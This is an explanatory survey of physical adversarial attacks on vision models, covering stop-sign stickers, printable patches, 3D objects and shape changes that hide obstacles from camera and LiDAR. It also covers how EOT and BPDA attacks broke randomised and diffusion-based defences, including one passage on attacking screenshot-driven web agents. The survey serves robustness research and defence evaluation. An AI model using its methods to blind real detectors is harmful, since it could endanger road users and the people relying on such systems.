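Lu and colleagues also tried to confine the changes to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would. This worked only occasionally on signs and never on faces. The sticker group reported a better result the same month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). They put two stickers on a real stop sign and ran YOLO on video of it. According to the group's blog post, *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017),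 YOLO found the sign only when the camera was about 3 to 4 feet away. The stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames. But the group gave no success rates in the note and withheld the algorithm, so other researchers could not yet check the result.

### A patch for any scene

A team at Google took the average in another direction. The turtle's makers had averaged over views of one object, and Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, averaged over whole scenes as well:

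maximise E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log P(y_target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The function A pastes the patch p into photograph x at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size. The program picks the photograph, location and transformation at random, so that the patch's effect cannot depend on a particular background. The formula does not limit how far the patch's colours may change, so the patch need not resemble anything. The attacker limits only how much of the picture it covers.

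In the main demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A person still sees a banana and a strange sticker. Brown and colleagues suggest that the attack works because a classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, and the patch is more conspicuous to it than any real object.

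Those percentages are the classifier's confidence in two photographs, not success rates. To measure success rates, Brown and colleagues pasted patches of various sizes into test pictures, using 400 random pictures for each size, and plotted the results as curves. They computed one patch using five ImageNet classifiers together, and also tested patches on a classifier that hadn't been used to compute them. Fooling an unfamiliar classifier in any scene required a much larger patch than ordinary attacks on a single image do. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, was far less effective than the computed patches.

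The physical evidence is more limited. A printed patch had some effect on a phone app that the team had not targeted, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. The team also advised readers who print the sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The patch still posed a different kind of threat from the turtle, because an attacker could compute it once and share the file, and anyone could print it without knowing the scene in which it would appear.

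Brown and colleagues did not attack a detector, but they expected that one would report a toaster where the patch was and still label the other objects correctly. Later patches computed for detectors have broader effects. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that its patches strongly suppress detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and substantially affect a newer type of detector built on transformers.

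### ShapeShifter: EOT against Faster R-CNN

In April 2018, researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel applied EOT directly to a detector. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, wanted Faster R-CNN to mistake a printed stop sign for a chosen object. Faster R-CNN may propose many overlapping regions for one sign, and the attack has to succeed in all of them. They therefore averaged over the regions as well as the views:

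minimise E_{x∼X, t∼T} [ (1/m) · Σ_i L(r_i, y_target) ] + c · ‖x′ − x_o‖²

L is the loss for region r_i, m is the number of regions, x_o is the original sign and x′ is the altered one. The program pasted the sign onto random background photographs x, randomly shifting, rotating and resizing it. A larger c keeps the altered sign closer to the original.

Faster R-CNN made this harder by discarding redundant regions in a step that has no usable gradient. At each iteration of the attack, Chen and colleagues ran the first stage, then treated the surviving regions as fixed while computing the gradient through the second stage. The turtle's program had treated poses as fixed in the same way. Chen and colleagues also let their program alter only the red part of the sign, so that the white letters stayed readable.

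They made one pattern to be labelled "person", one to be labelled "sports ball" and one to cause any error. They photographed the signs indoors from the same 15 combinations of distance and angle that the sticker group had used. Faster R-CNN labelled the first sign a person in 87% of the photographs and missed or mislabelled it in 93% overall. The sports-ball sign got its target label in 40% but also caused an error in 93%. Weaker versions of the two patterns got their target labels in 13% and 27%. Most of the strong patterns failed at 60 degrees, an angle the program had not simulated.

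For the drive-by tests, Chen and colleagues put each altered sign next to a real one in a car park, drove towards them from about 200 feet away, and checked every frame.

| Pattern | Frames | Detected as a stop sign | Given the target label | Not detected at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | – | 361 |

The detector reported a bird in the remaining six frames of the last video. It found the real sign in every frame of all three videos.

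This was a much better test of the majority-vote argument of July 2017 than the Illinois team's experiment, in which the detector had missed most of the clean signs at the longer distance. Here the detector found every clean sign but found the altered ones in only one of 1,217 frames, so a majority vote over those frames would still have missed them.

The attack needed white-box access, however, and it transferred unevenly. Chen and colleagues ran the indoor photographs through seven other detectors. With the "person" pattern, three detectors found a stop sign in at most 4 of the 15 photographs, and the other four found one in at least 11. The pattern meant to cause any error hardly transferred, since six of the seven detectors found the stop sign every time.

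### July 2018: signs that disappear

The sticker group published its full method and success rates in July 2018 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They attacked YOLO v2, which uses a 19-by-19 grid with five candidate boxes per cell, or 1,805 in total. Their program lowered the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes, averaged over many views. If that maximum falls below the detection threshold, the detector does not report the sign.

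Their early attempts failed whenever the sign moved in the picture, so they placed and rotated it at random in every round of the optimisation. They also replaced the old penalty on large changes with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, because pixelated patterns worked less well at a distance. To test each sign, they started filming 30 feet away and stopped once it had left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

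| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The patterns were computed for YOLO v2 alone, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure how well they transfer to another detector. Indoors, the poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO, but outdoors its effect on Faster R-CNN fell by more than half. The paper doesn't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign, and some frames showed only part of the sign. The Faster R-CNN model also reported objects only at 80% confidence or more, which makes misses more likely. These rates are therefore harder to interpret than those from the car park, where a real sign stood beside the altered one.

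The group also tried the reverse, making a detector register a stop sign where there was none. They put several copies of a computed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They had spent less time on this attack and called the results preliminary.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) found in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that a physical patch could still make a detector miss traffic signs. They caught the attack in real time by comparing the detector's output with that of a second model that outlines each object.

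### What each side had conceded by the end of 2018

The Illinois researchers had given up the claim that no physical pattern could be shown to fool a detector. The end of their December paper acknowledges that they had made one. They still did not accept that such patterns could be subtle. Every pattern that worked across views had needed large changes, and they took this as a sign that predicting boxes gives a detector some natural protection.

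Their opponents conceded much of this. The sticker group wrote in 2018 that the physical variations in its classifier attack were "insufficient to extend to object detectors", which had been the main point of the October reply. Chen and colleagues called their patterns overt and expected that a person would probably notice them, though without mistaking the sign for something else. The two sides came closer on visibility mainly because the attackers had changed their aim. The cat of July 2017 was supposed to look like an ordinary photograph, whereas the stickers and patches only had to look like graffiti or art.

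No one claimed to have fooled a car. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector in isolation and left open whether the attack would defeat a vehicle's whole control system. Chen and colleagues doubted that many real systems use an off-the-shelf detector trained to find objects such as sports balls. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reported the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems.

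The remaining disagreement was partly about what counts as a problem. The Illinois team had asked how well a detector works over an ordinary drive. Ilyas told MIT CSAIL that research on adversarial examples is about "the worst case instead of the average case", and by that standard one sign that fools a detector is enough to be a problem. The detector attacks had all used flat signs and stickers, and Chen and colleagues left 3D-printed objects like the turtle to future work.

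## 2018 to 2026: the same method as a test of defences

The turtle's makers could not know the angle from which a camera would photograph it, so they averaged over possible viewpoints, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Many defences proposed in 2017 and 2018 created similar uncertainty for an attacker by randomly changing each image before classifying it, for example by resizing it or dropping some of its pixels. A white-box attacker cannot predict the particular change but knows how the changes are generated, and can therefore use EOT to average over them.

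In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this idea to attack published defences. Athalye was also the first author of the turtle paper, and both papers appeared at ICML 2018. The three researchers examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, which had not accepted the turtle paper. The papers proposing these defences claimed that they withstood a white-box attacker, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on spoiling the attacker's gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly.

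### Obfuscated gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, without making the classifier any harder to fool. Researchers already called this gradient masking when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the defence's design causes the masking. They distinguished three kinds and matched each with an attack.

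| Kind | Cause | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step has no usable derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA): run the defence unchanged, but compute the gradient through a smooth substitute |
| Stochastic | The defence changes the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs every time | EOT: average the gradient over many random draws |
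| Exploding or vanishing | The image goes through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing | Reparameterisation: write the image as a function of other variables and search over those |

The simplest form of BPDA suits defences that clean up an image and return a very similar one. The attacker runs the cleaning step as usual, then computes the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged.

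### Why one noisy gradient misleads

Suppose that a defence crops each image at random, and the attacker wants to know whether to brighten a certain pixel. For 40% of the crops the gradient at that pixel is +5, and for the other 60% it is −2. The average is:

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8

Brightening the pixel therefore helps overall, but a gradient from a single crop has the wrong sign 60% of the time. The usual loop of gradient steps uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each pixel by a fixed amount. With one crop per step, the loop would darken this pixel more often than brighten it, and more steps would not help.

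If the attacker averages the gradients from 10 crops at each step, the average has the right sign, positive, when at least three of the 10 gradients are +5, which happens about 83% of the time. With 40 crops, the number of views in each of the turtle's batches, this rises to about 93%.

When an evaluator uses one crop per step, the attack fails to find images that would fool the classifier, even though they exist, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the defence works. Success is also harder to judge, because a randomised defence may label the same image correctly once and wrongly the next time.

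### The randomised defences of ICLR 2018

Xie and colleagues had built their defence around Inception v3, the classifier that the turtle fooled. The defence enlarges each image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, placing it at a random position. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack prepared for a small, fixed set of combinations, and the classifier still got 32.8% of the images it had recognised before the attack right. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

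Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as the July 2017 cat, made for five fixed zooms, had failed at the zooms in between. When they drew new combinations at every step, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Their attack also produced the randomly chosen target class for every image, even when success required the classifier to be wrong 10 times out of 10. They changed no colour value by more than 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8 of the 256 levels.

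Guo and colleagues had tested five ways of transforming an image. The strongest kept accuracy above 60% under attack, and they thought it particularly important that the attacker could not know the random choices. One transformation, cropping and rescaling, is close to Luo and colleagues' 2015 defence, and EOT alone defeated it. Two others were both random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and the other rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs. EOT and BPDA together defeated these, and accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%.

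A third defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units in the network. Its inventors had tested it only with a one-step attack. Averaging 10 gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%, again with changes of up to 0.031.

EOT thus helped break three of the seven defences. The other four failed for other reasons, one of them only partly. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not lower the accuracy claimed for either. The better-known defence, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on small CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 0.031, far below the 95% that an ordinary classifier reaches on unaltered images.

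### New rules for evaluators

Averaging over randomness soon became part of the standard advice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist for testing defences. Its nine authors included Goodfellow and Kurakin, who had run the printed-page experiment. For randomised defences, the paper recommends repeating each attack step over several random draws. It also recommends attacking the defence with the random choice fixed at one value. If that attack fails, it is probably faulty. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and check that the success rate begins to fall.

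The checklist also addresses the Xie group's argument that a large number of possible random choices protects a classifier. Carlini and colleagues write that an exponentially large set of choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an image that fools the classifier under a moderate number of them often fools it under new ones too. A defence may keep its random choices secret if it makes them afresh each time and the attacker knows their distribution. Evaluators usually check for masked gradients with attacks that need no gradient, but Carlini and colleagues warn that these do badly against randomised models. They also advise against following the list mindlessly.

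In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all 13 of the recent defences they tested, even though most had already faced adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. The share of defence papers that tried such attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

ME-Net drops random pixels from an image and estimates them from the rest. Its inventors had tested it with BPDA and restarted the attack many times, but they based each step on a single random choice of pixels instead of averaging over many. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced their result of 35% accuracy under attack, then averaged over 40 random choices per step, which reduced accuracy to 15%. For a version with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same type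 of network more than 40%, so adding ME-Net had made the network weaker, probably because it had been trained against an attack that was too weak.

Another defence, mixup inference, blends an image with several random others and averages the classifier's scores. Its inventors tested it incorrectly, by running several attacks separately and averaging the finished images, and measured about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged within each step of the attack, by computing the gradient through the whole blending process. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

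### Whether averaging is necessary

By 2022, researchers widely assumed that randomness defeats ordinary attacks and that EOT is needed to overcome it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). They reran published attacks with the original code but used only one random draw per step, taking more steps or smaller ones where necessary.

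| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success with EOT | Steps without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo's transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie's resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

An attack using 200 gradients per image, instead of 30,000, broke Xie's defence, which was meant to make a thorough attack impossible. Attacks without EOT also broke two defences from Tramèr's study, succeeding in 98.4% and 96.1% of cases.

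Gao and colleagues explain that an ordinary attack uses a new random draw at every step, so taking many steps partly averages out the randomness. The cropping example above was an unlucky case, in which most single draws pointed the wrong way. If 60% of them pointed the right way, 100 steps would include about 60 right moves and 40 wrong ones, and the pixel would end up about 20 steps in the right direction.

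These attacks only had to produce a wrong label, whereas the 2018 attacks on Xie's and Guo's defences had produced a chosen one. Gao's group note that targeted attacks are more likely to benefit from EOT. They also found that EOT helps when the randomness is strong. Against a defence that adds heavy random noise, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and 10 draws per step, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, using 1,000 gradients in both cases. The group therefore do not argue against using EOT in evaluations. They object to using it on a weak defence that a simpler attack would have broken, because this makes the defence look stronger than it was.

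According to Gao and colleagues, adding more randomness does not fix these defences, because it also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. To recover that accuracy, the defender trains the classifier on randomly changed images, but this teaches it to ignore the changes, so they no longer protect it.

They prove this for a very simple case. Each "image" is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with an average of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move an image by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

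| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao's group measure robustness by the share in the third column. The defence raises that share only because it makes the model misclassify many more images before any attack. Accuracy under attack, the more usual measure, falls. The apparent gain disappears once the defender restores accuracy on unattacked images.

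Experiments on photographs showed the same trade-off. When Gao's group combined up to six random transformations and retrained the classifier on the transformed images, its accuracy on ordinary images recovered to over 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) also supports their view, reporting that replacing the random part of several defences with a fixed one did not make them weaker.

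Randomness still has some uses. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary for general readers by Gao's group, says that randomness hinders black-box attackers who can submit only a few images. The group's criticism of stochastic defences does not extend to randomised smoothing, which adds noise to certify how robust a particular answer is. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that more randomness makes high-confidence errors harder to produce, even when an EOT attack succeeds.

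### Diffusion models as purifiers

Since 2022, much of the argument has been about defences that use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Researchers call this process purification. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image.

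To get DiffPure's exact gradient, an evaluator has to compute it back through every noise-removing step, and storing all the steps takes more memory than most computers have. Nie's group therefore combined EOT with an approximate gradient, and reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack changed no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether that approximation was good enough. *ADBM* (2024) used an improved attack and reported accuracy between 42% and 49% for DiffPure, depending on how much noise the defence added.

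Du, Hill and Cai confirmed the lower range in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026). Their program saves only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when the gradient calculation reaches it. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant, however many steps the purifier takes. They tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with 20 random draws per step, once with BPDA's shortcut and once with the exact gradient. They purified each finished image 50 times to judge it.

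| Purifier | Accuracy without attack | With EOT and BPDA | With EOT and exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| A diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| An energy-based model | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

Both attacks average over the same number of draws, so the difference comes from the gradients. Averaging removes random error, but it cannot correct a gradient that is wrong in every draw. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's failure here to its assumption that the defence returns nearly the same image. That is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but a diffusion purifier alters even clean images considerably.

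The energy-based model is another kind of purifier, which makes 1,500 small random adjustments to an image. *Stochastic Security* (2020) introduced it and reported 54.9% accuracy under attack. Mitch Hill co-wrote both that paper and the one that reduced the figure to 6.1%. The lower figure is for a version retrained with smoother internal functions, which the exact-gradient method needs. On 100 larger photographs from ImageNet, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. Nie's group had reported 41% and 44%.

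### One purification or many

An image that fools a purifier once may not fool it again. Du and colleagues attacked DiffPure three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy in the three runs was 48%, 57% and 58% when measured with one purification per image, and 55%, 57% and 58% when measured with 50.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an average understates the danger, because an attacker such as a spammer can submit the same image repeatedly until it gets through. They therefore count an attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to a wrong label. By that standard, accuracy under diffusion purification drops below 17.19%. The figure of about 42% is compatible with this result because it describes the typical answer to an image, not the worst of several.

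Kassis and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some protection. They then used perturbations that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, which reduced accuracy to about 0% even with the vote.

Researchers also disagree about whether plain averaging is the best attack on a purifier. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over every purification gives a poor gradient, and that an attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues found errors in DiffHammer's gradient code. When they ran tests with correct gradients, attacks that used such techniques were weaker than ordinary ones.

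### The cost of enough samples

The number of draws can greatly change the result. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that raising the draws per step from 5 to 20 lowered its own randomised defence's accuracy under attack by about 19 points at the larger perturbation limits. At the largest limit, 6 of those points came from the increase from 10 to 20, so 20 draws may still have been too few. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128.

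Twenty draws per step has nevertheless become common in attacks on purifiers. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps with 20 draws each, so it computes 4,000 exact gradients per image, each through a complete purification. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a single successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors. Evaluators save time by testing fewer images or weakening the attack. *NADD* (2026) measures accuracy under attack on 512 images, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) limits its attack to 20 steps and 8 draws.

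High scores for new defences therefore need careful reading. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.56% accuracy for its purifier on CIFAR-10, more than twice what Du's group measured for DiffPure. Both tests used the same perturbation limit and 20 draws. But the attack on TARO's purifier ran for only 20 steps and approximated the gradient through it. DiffPure also looked strong under an approximate gradient, so TARO's figure may fall in the same way.

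Some defenders still count a slower attack as protection. *MOAT* (2026) resizes images at random and argues that an attacker would need EOT, which would make the attack much slower. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had rejected that reasoning in 2018, arguing that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. Delay may still deter an attacker with little time or money, but the 200 gradients that defeated Xie's defence suggest that defenders can easily overestimate the delay.

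Evaluators now apply the same test to AI agents that operate websites from screenshots. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) attacked such agents on web-shop pages. One defence, which needs little computation, adds random noise to the screenshot. Agents using it kept 39.6% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but only 12.1% against one who knew and averaged just two noise draws per step.

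## 2019 to 2026: later adversarial objects and the models they were tested on

While evaluators used EOT to test defences, other researchers continued using it to make deceptive objects. The turtle experiment had four limitations. The turtle lost its false label from some viewpoints, its makers knew the classifier's internals, the only sensor was an ordinary camera, and no machine acted on the classifier's output. Later teams addressed each of these limitations, though usually one at a time and often only in simulation. The most direct successor to the turtle came in 2023, when a team in Beijing printed 20 adversarial objects. Even classifiers that the team had not used to make the objects often gave them the labels the team had chosen.

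### Every viewpoint

Yao, So and colleagues (2020), in *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects*, asked whether a texture could fool a classifier from every side. They built 3D models of two running shoes, a pineapple, a power drill and a teddy bear from photographs, but did not print anything. They rendered each model from the same distance at every whole degree of vertical and horizontal angle, which gave 180 × 360, or 64,800, views per object.

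Their program goes through a set of training views one by one. If Inception v3 still recognises the object in a view, the program takes a small step that makes the correct label less probable:

T ← T + 0.001 · sign(∇_T L), with L = −log P(y_true | view)

T is the texture. The program skips any view that the classifier already mislabels, and it stops only when no training view gets the correct label. EOT raises an average over views, so it can produce a texture that fails to fool the classifier in a few of them, while Yao's loop keeps adjusting the texture for those views.

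| Object | Misread before the attack | Misread after training on 7,200 views | Misread after training on 648 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey running shoe | 34.9% | 100% | over 99% |
| Black running shoe | 34.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Pineapple | 8.8% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Power drill | 23.0% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Teddy bear | 10.2% | 99.94% | 81.9% |

The two shoes fooled the classifier from every position tested, but it still recognised the pineapple in eight views, the drill in five and the bear in 42. Yao and colleagues tested far more angles than the turtle's makers did, but without printing errors or changes in distance. Their goal was also easier, because any wrong label counted as a success. The printed turtle had already scored 98% by that measure.

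Their grid also oversamples views from above and below the object. About half of the views are from more than 45 degrees above or below the horizontal, a region that covers only 29% of all directions. This hardly matters when the attack succeeds from nearly every view, but it may distort the error rates for the unaltered objects.

The attacker has to optimise all the views together. In *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024) altered photographs of eight objects one at a time to fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. CLIP labelled only 2.1% of the altered photographs correctly. The researchers then built a 3D model of each object from its altered photographs and rendered it. CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 12.5% on views from the original camera positions, but only from 91.2% to 35.4% on views from new positions.

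The difference was clearest for a fire hydrant, which CLIP recognised in under 9% of the renderings from the old positions but in five of the six from new ones. The method did not keep the changes to neighbouring photographs consistent, so some of them probably cancelled out when the software merged the photographs into a single object. Zeybey and colleagues tested only six new views per object, and they did not print anything either.

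An attacker can also project a pattern onto an object instead of altering its surface. One earlier projector attack was limited to a single classifier and a fixed camera position, and another used several classifiers together. *VIPA* (2026) combines the loss from several views, as EOT does, and presents its method as the first projector attack that works across both viewpoints and classifiers.

### Classifiers the attacker had not inspected

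Yao and colleagues also tested transfer, using the grey shoe and 12 networks. They made one texture for each network and tried it on the other 11. The texture made for Inception v3 caused errors in at least 93% of views on every other network. The lowest error rate was 46%, for the texture made for MNASNet and tested on AlexNet.

These rates include views that the networks misclassified even without the new textures. AlexNet misclassified the unaltered shoe in 36% of views. If the new textures never corrected a mistake, the one from MNASNet made AlexNet misclassify about 16% of the views it had been getting right, while the one from Inception v3 did so for about 89%.

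Part of the difference may come from the size of the changes. The program limited the size of each step but not the total change, and it went through the training views 19 times for Inception v3 and six times for MNASNet. This can't be the whole explanation, because a texture made for GoogLeNet transferred well after eight passes.

Getting a chosen label from an unfamiliar model is much harder. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) first tried a method that adjusts the colour and position of each corner of the object's mesh separately. It worked in 99.9% of simulated views on ResNet-101, the classifier the adjustments were fitted to, but in less than 9% on each of ten others.

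Their own method starts from photographs of the object and fits a neural radiance field, or NeRF. In their version, a grid of stored numbers and a small neural network together give the colour of every point on the surface. The attack changes the grid and the network instead of the colours themselves. A change to one of these numbers can affect many points at once, which probably makes it harder for the program to exploit the quirks of a single classifier. The objective is otherwise close to the turtle's:

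minimise E_{v∼V} [ L(f(I_v), y_target) ] + β · R

I_v is the rendering from viewpoint v, f is the known classifier, and L is its loss for the target class. R measures how far the object differs from the original in colour and shape, and β is the weight on R. The program also moves the mesh vertices slightly and uses EOT to account for changes in pose, distance, contrast and blur.

Huang and colleagues printed ten objects made to fool ResNet-101 and ten made to fool DenseNet-121, with randomly chosen target classes. They placed each object on three different backgrounds and circled it with a phone for about 20 seconds, which gave 200 frames of each object on each background. The frames did not show the underside. In the table, the ranges for the printed objects cover all three backgrounds.

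| Objects made for | Method and test | Target label from that classifier | Target label from ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Separate mesh points, simulated | 99.9% | 1–9% |
| ResNet-101 | NeRF, simulated | 89.0% | 52–89% |
| ResNet-101 | NeRF, printed | 76–92% | 21–90% |
| DenseNet-121 | Separate mesh points, simulated | 99.1% | 1–4% |
| DenseNet-121 | NeRF, simulated | 96.7% | 36–71% |
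| DenseNet-121 | NeRF, printed | 79–85% | 21–77% |

The two sets of printed objects averaged 83% and 82% on the classifiers used to make them, nearly the same as the turtle's 82%. They averaged 52% and 38% on the other ten classifiers. Inception v3, one of those ten, gave the target label in about 56% of frames for the first set and 35% for the second.

This fills the most serious gap in the turtle experiment, although an attacker could not rely on any particular object. ResNet-50 gave the target label for the same ten objects in 42% of frames on one background and 85% on another. Huang and colleagues also do not explain how they chose which objects to print. With only ten in each set, a few unusually good or bad ones could shift the averages considerably.

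The two teams' results differed because their attacks had different goals. Yao's textures transferred well because any wrong label counted as a success, and networks often misclassify the same pictures but assign them different wrong labels, as Alcorn's group had found. The method that changed each mesh point separately had to produce one particular label, and it almost never did so on a network that had not been used to create the attack.

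Making objects transfer better also makes them look less natural. With a small β, Huang's objects fooled most of the classifiers in over 80% of simulated views. Raising β a hundredfold kept them closer to the original, but the lowest fooling rate fell to just above 30%. In May 2026, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* still described transfer as a main obstacle for painted 3D objects, but treated robustness to physical conditions as a problem that better renderers had largely solved.

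### Cameras and lasers together

Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses and records the scene as a cloud of points. The turtle's adversarial colouring would barely affect LiDAR because it doesn't change the object's shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) therefore changed the shape in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. A dent or bump moves points in the LiDAR cloud and changes the shading in the camera image.

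Cao and colleagues attacked the detectors in two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, with white-box access. Both systems run separate networks for the camera and the LiDAR and combine the results by fixed rules. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, because no rule can recover an object that neither network detects.

Their program moved each corner of an object's mesh by up to 2 cm along each axis. They inserted the altered objects into 100 recorded street scenes in which the combined system had detected the unaltered versions. Both networks missed a traffic cone and a bench in every scene, and a child's toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on the networks. Random dents of similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. Using EOT to average over positions and rotations raised the cone's success rate from about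 80% to 96% at distances between 5 and 35 metres.

The physical tests were smaller:

- **Full-size cube, LiDAR only.** The team printed a 75 cm cube and drove around it in a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR. Apollo's LiDAR network found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. The team lost access to the car before they could test a camera on it.
- **Miniature cone, both sensors.** They printed a cone at 1:6.67 scale, about 15 cm tall, and put it on a paper road in front of a phone camera and a real LiDAR. Apollo detected the ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions. The altered cone escaped both networks at 18.

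The miniature positions correspond to only 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. By the team's figures, a car travelling at 25 mph needs 7 metres to brake, so it must detect a cone from at least that far away. The evidence for longer distances comes from inserted objects rather than printed ones. The team also tested the miniature cone on an older Apollo LiDAR network that they had not used to design it, and the cone went undetected at 17 of 20 positions. The camera network was the same in both tests, so only the LiDAR half of the system was different.

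Cao and colleagues connected Apollo to a driving simulator to find out whether a missed cone would cause a crash. At 30 km/h, the simulated car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. They did not try this with a real car, citing cost and safety. They also did not test systems that combine the two sensors inside a single neural network.

### Models that answer in words

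The classifier that the turtle fooled could choose only among 1,000 labels. Many newer models describe a picture in a sentence or answer questions about it, so an attacker has no fixed list of outputs to aim at. Huang and colleagues tested their simulated objects on BLIP, a captioning model they had not used to make the objects. BLIP's captions contained the target label for 32% of 300 pictures. A detector that searches for any object a user names in text detected the target in 77%.

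That second figure is hard to interpret without a test on unaltered objects. A detector prompted to find a stove may put a box round a loaf of bread because nothing else is there. The captions are better evidence because BLIP could have produced any caption.

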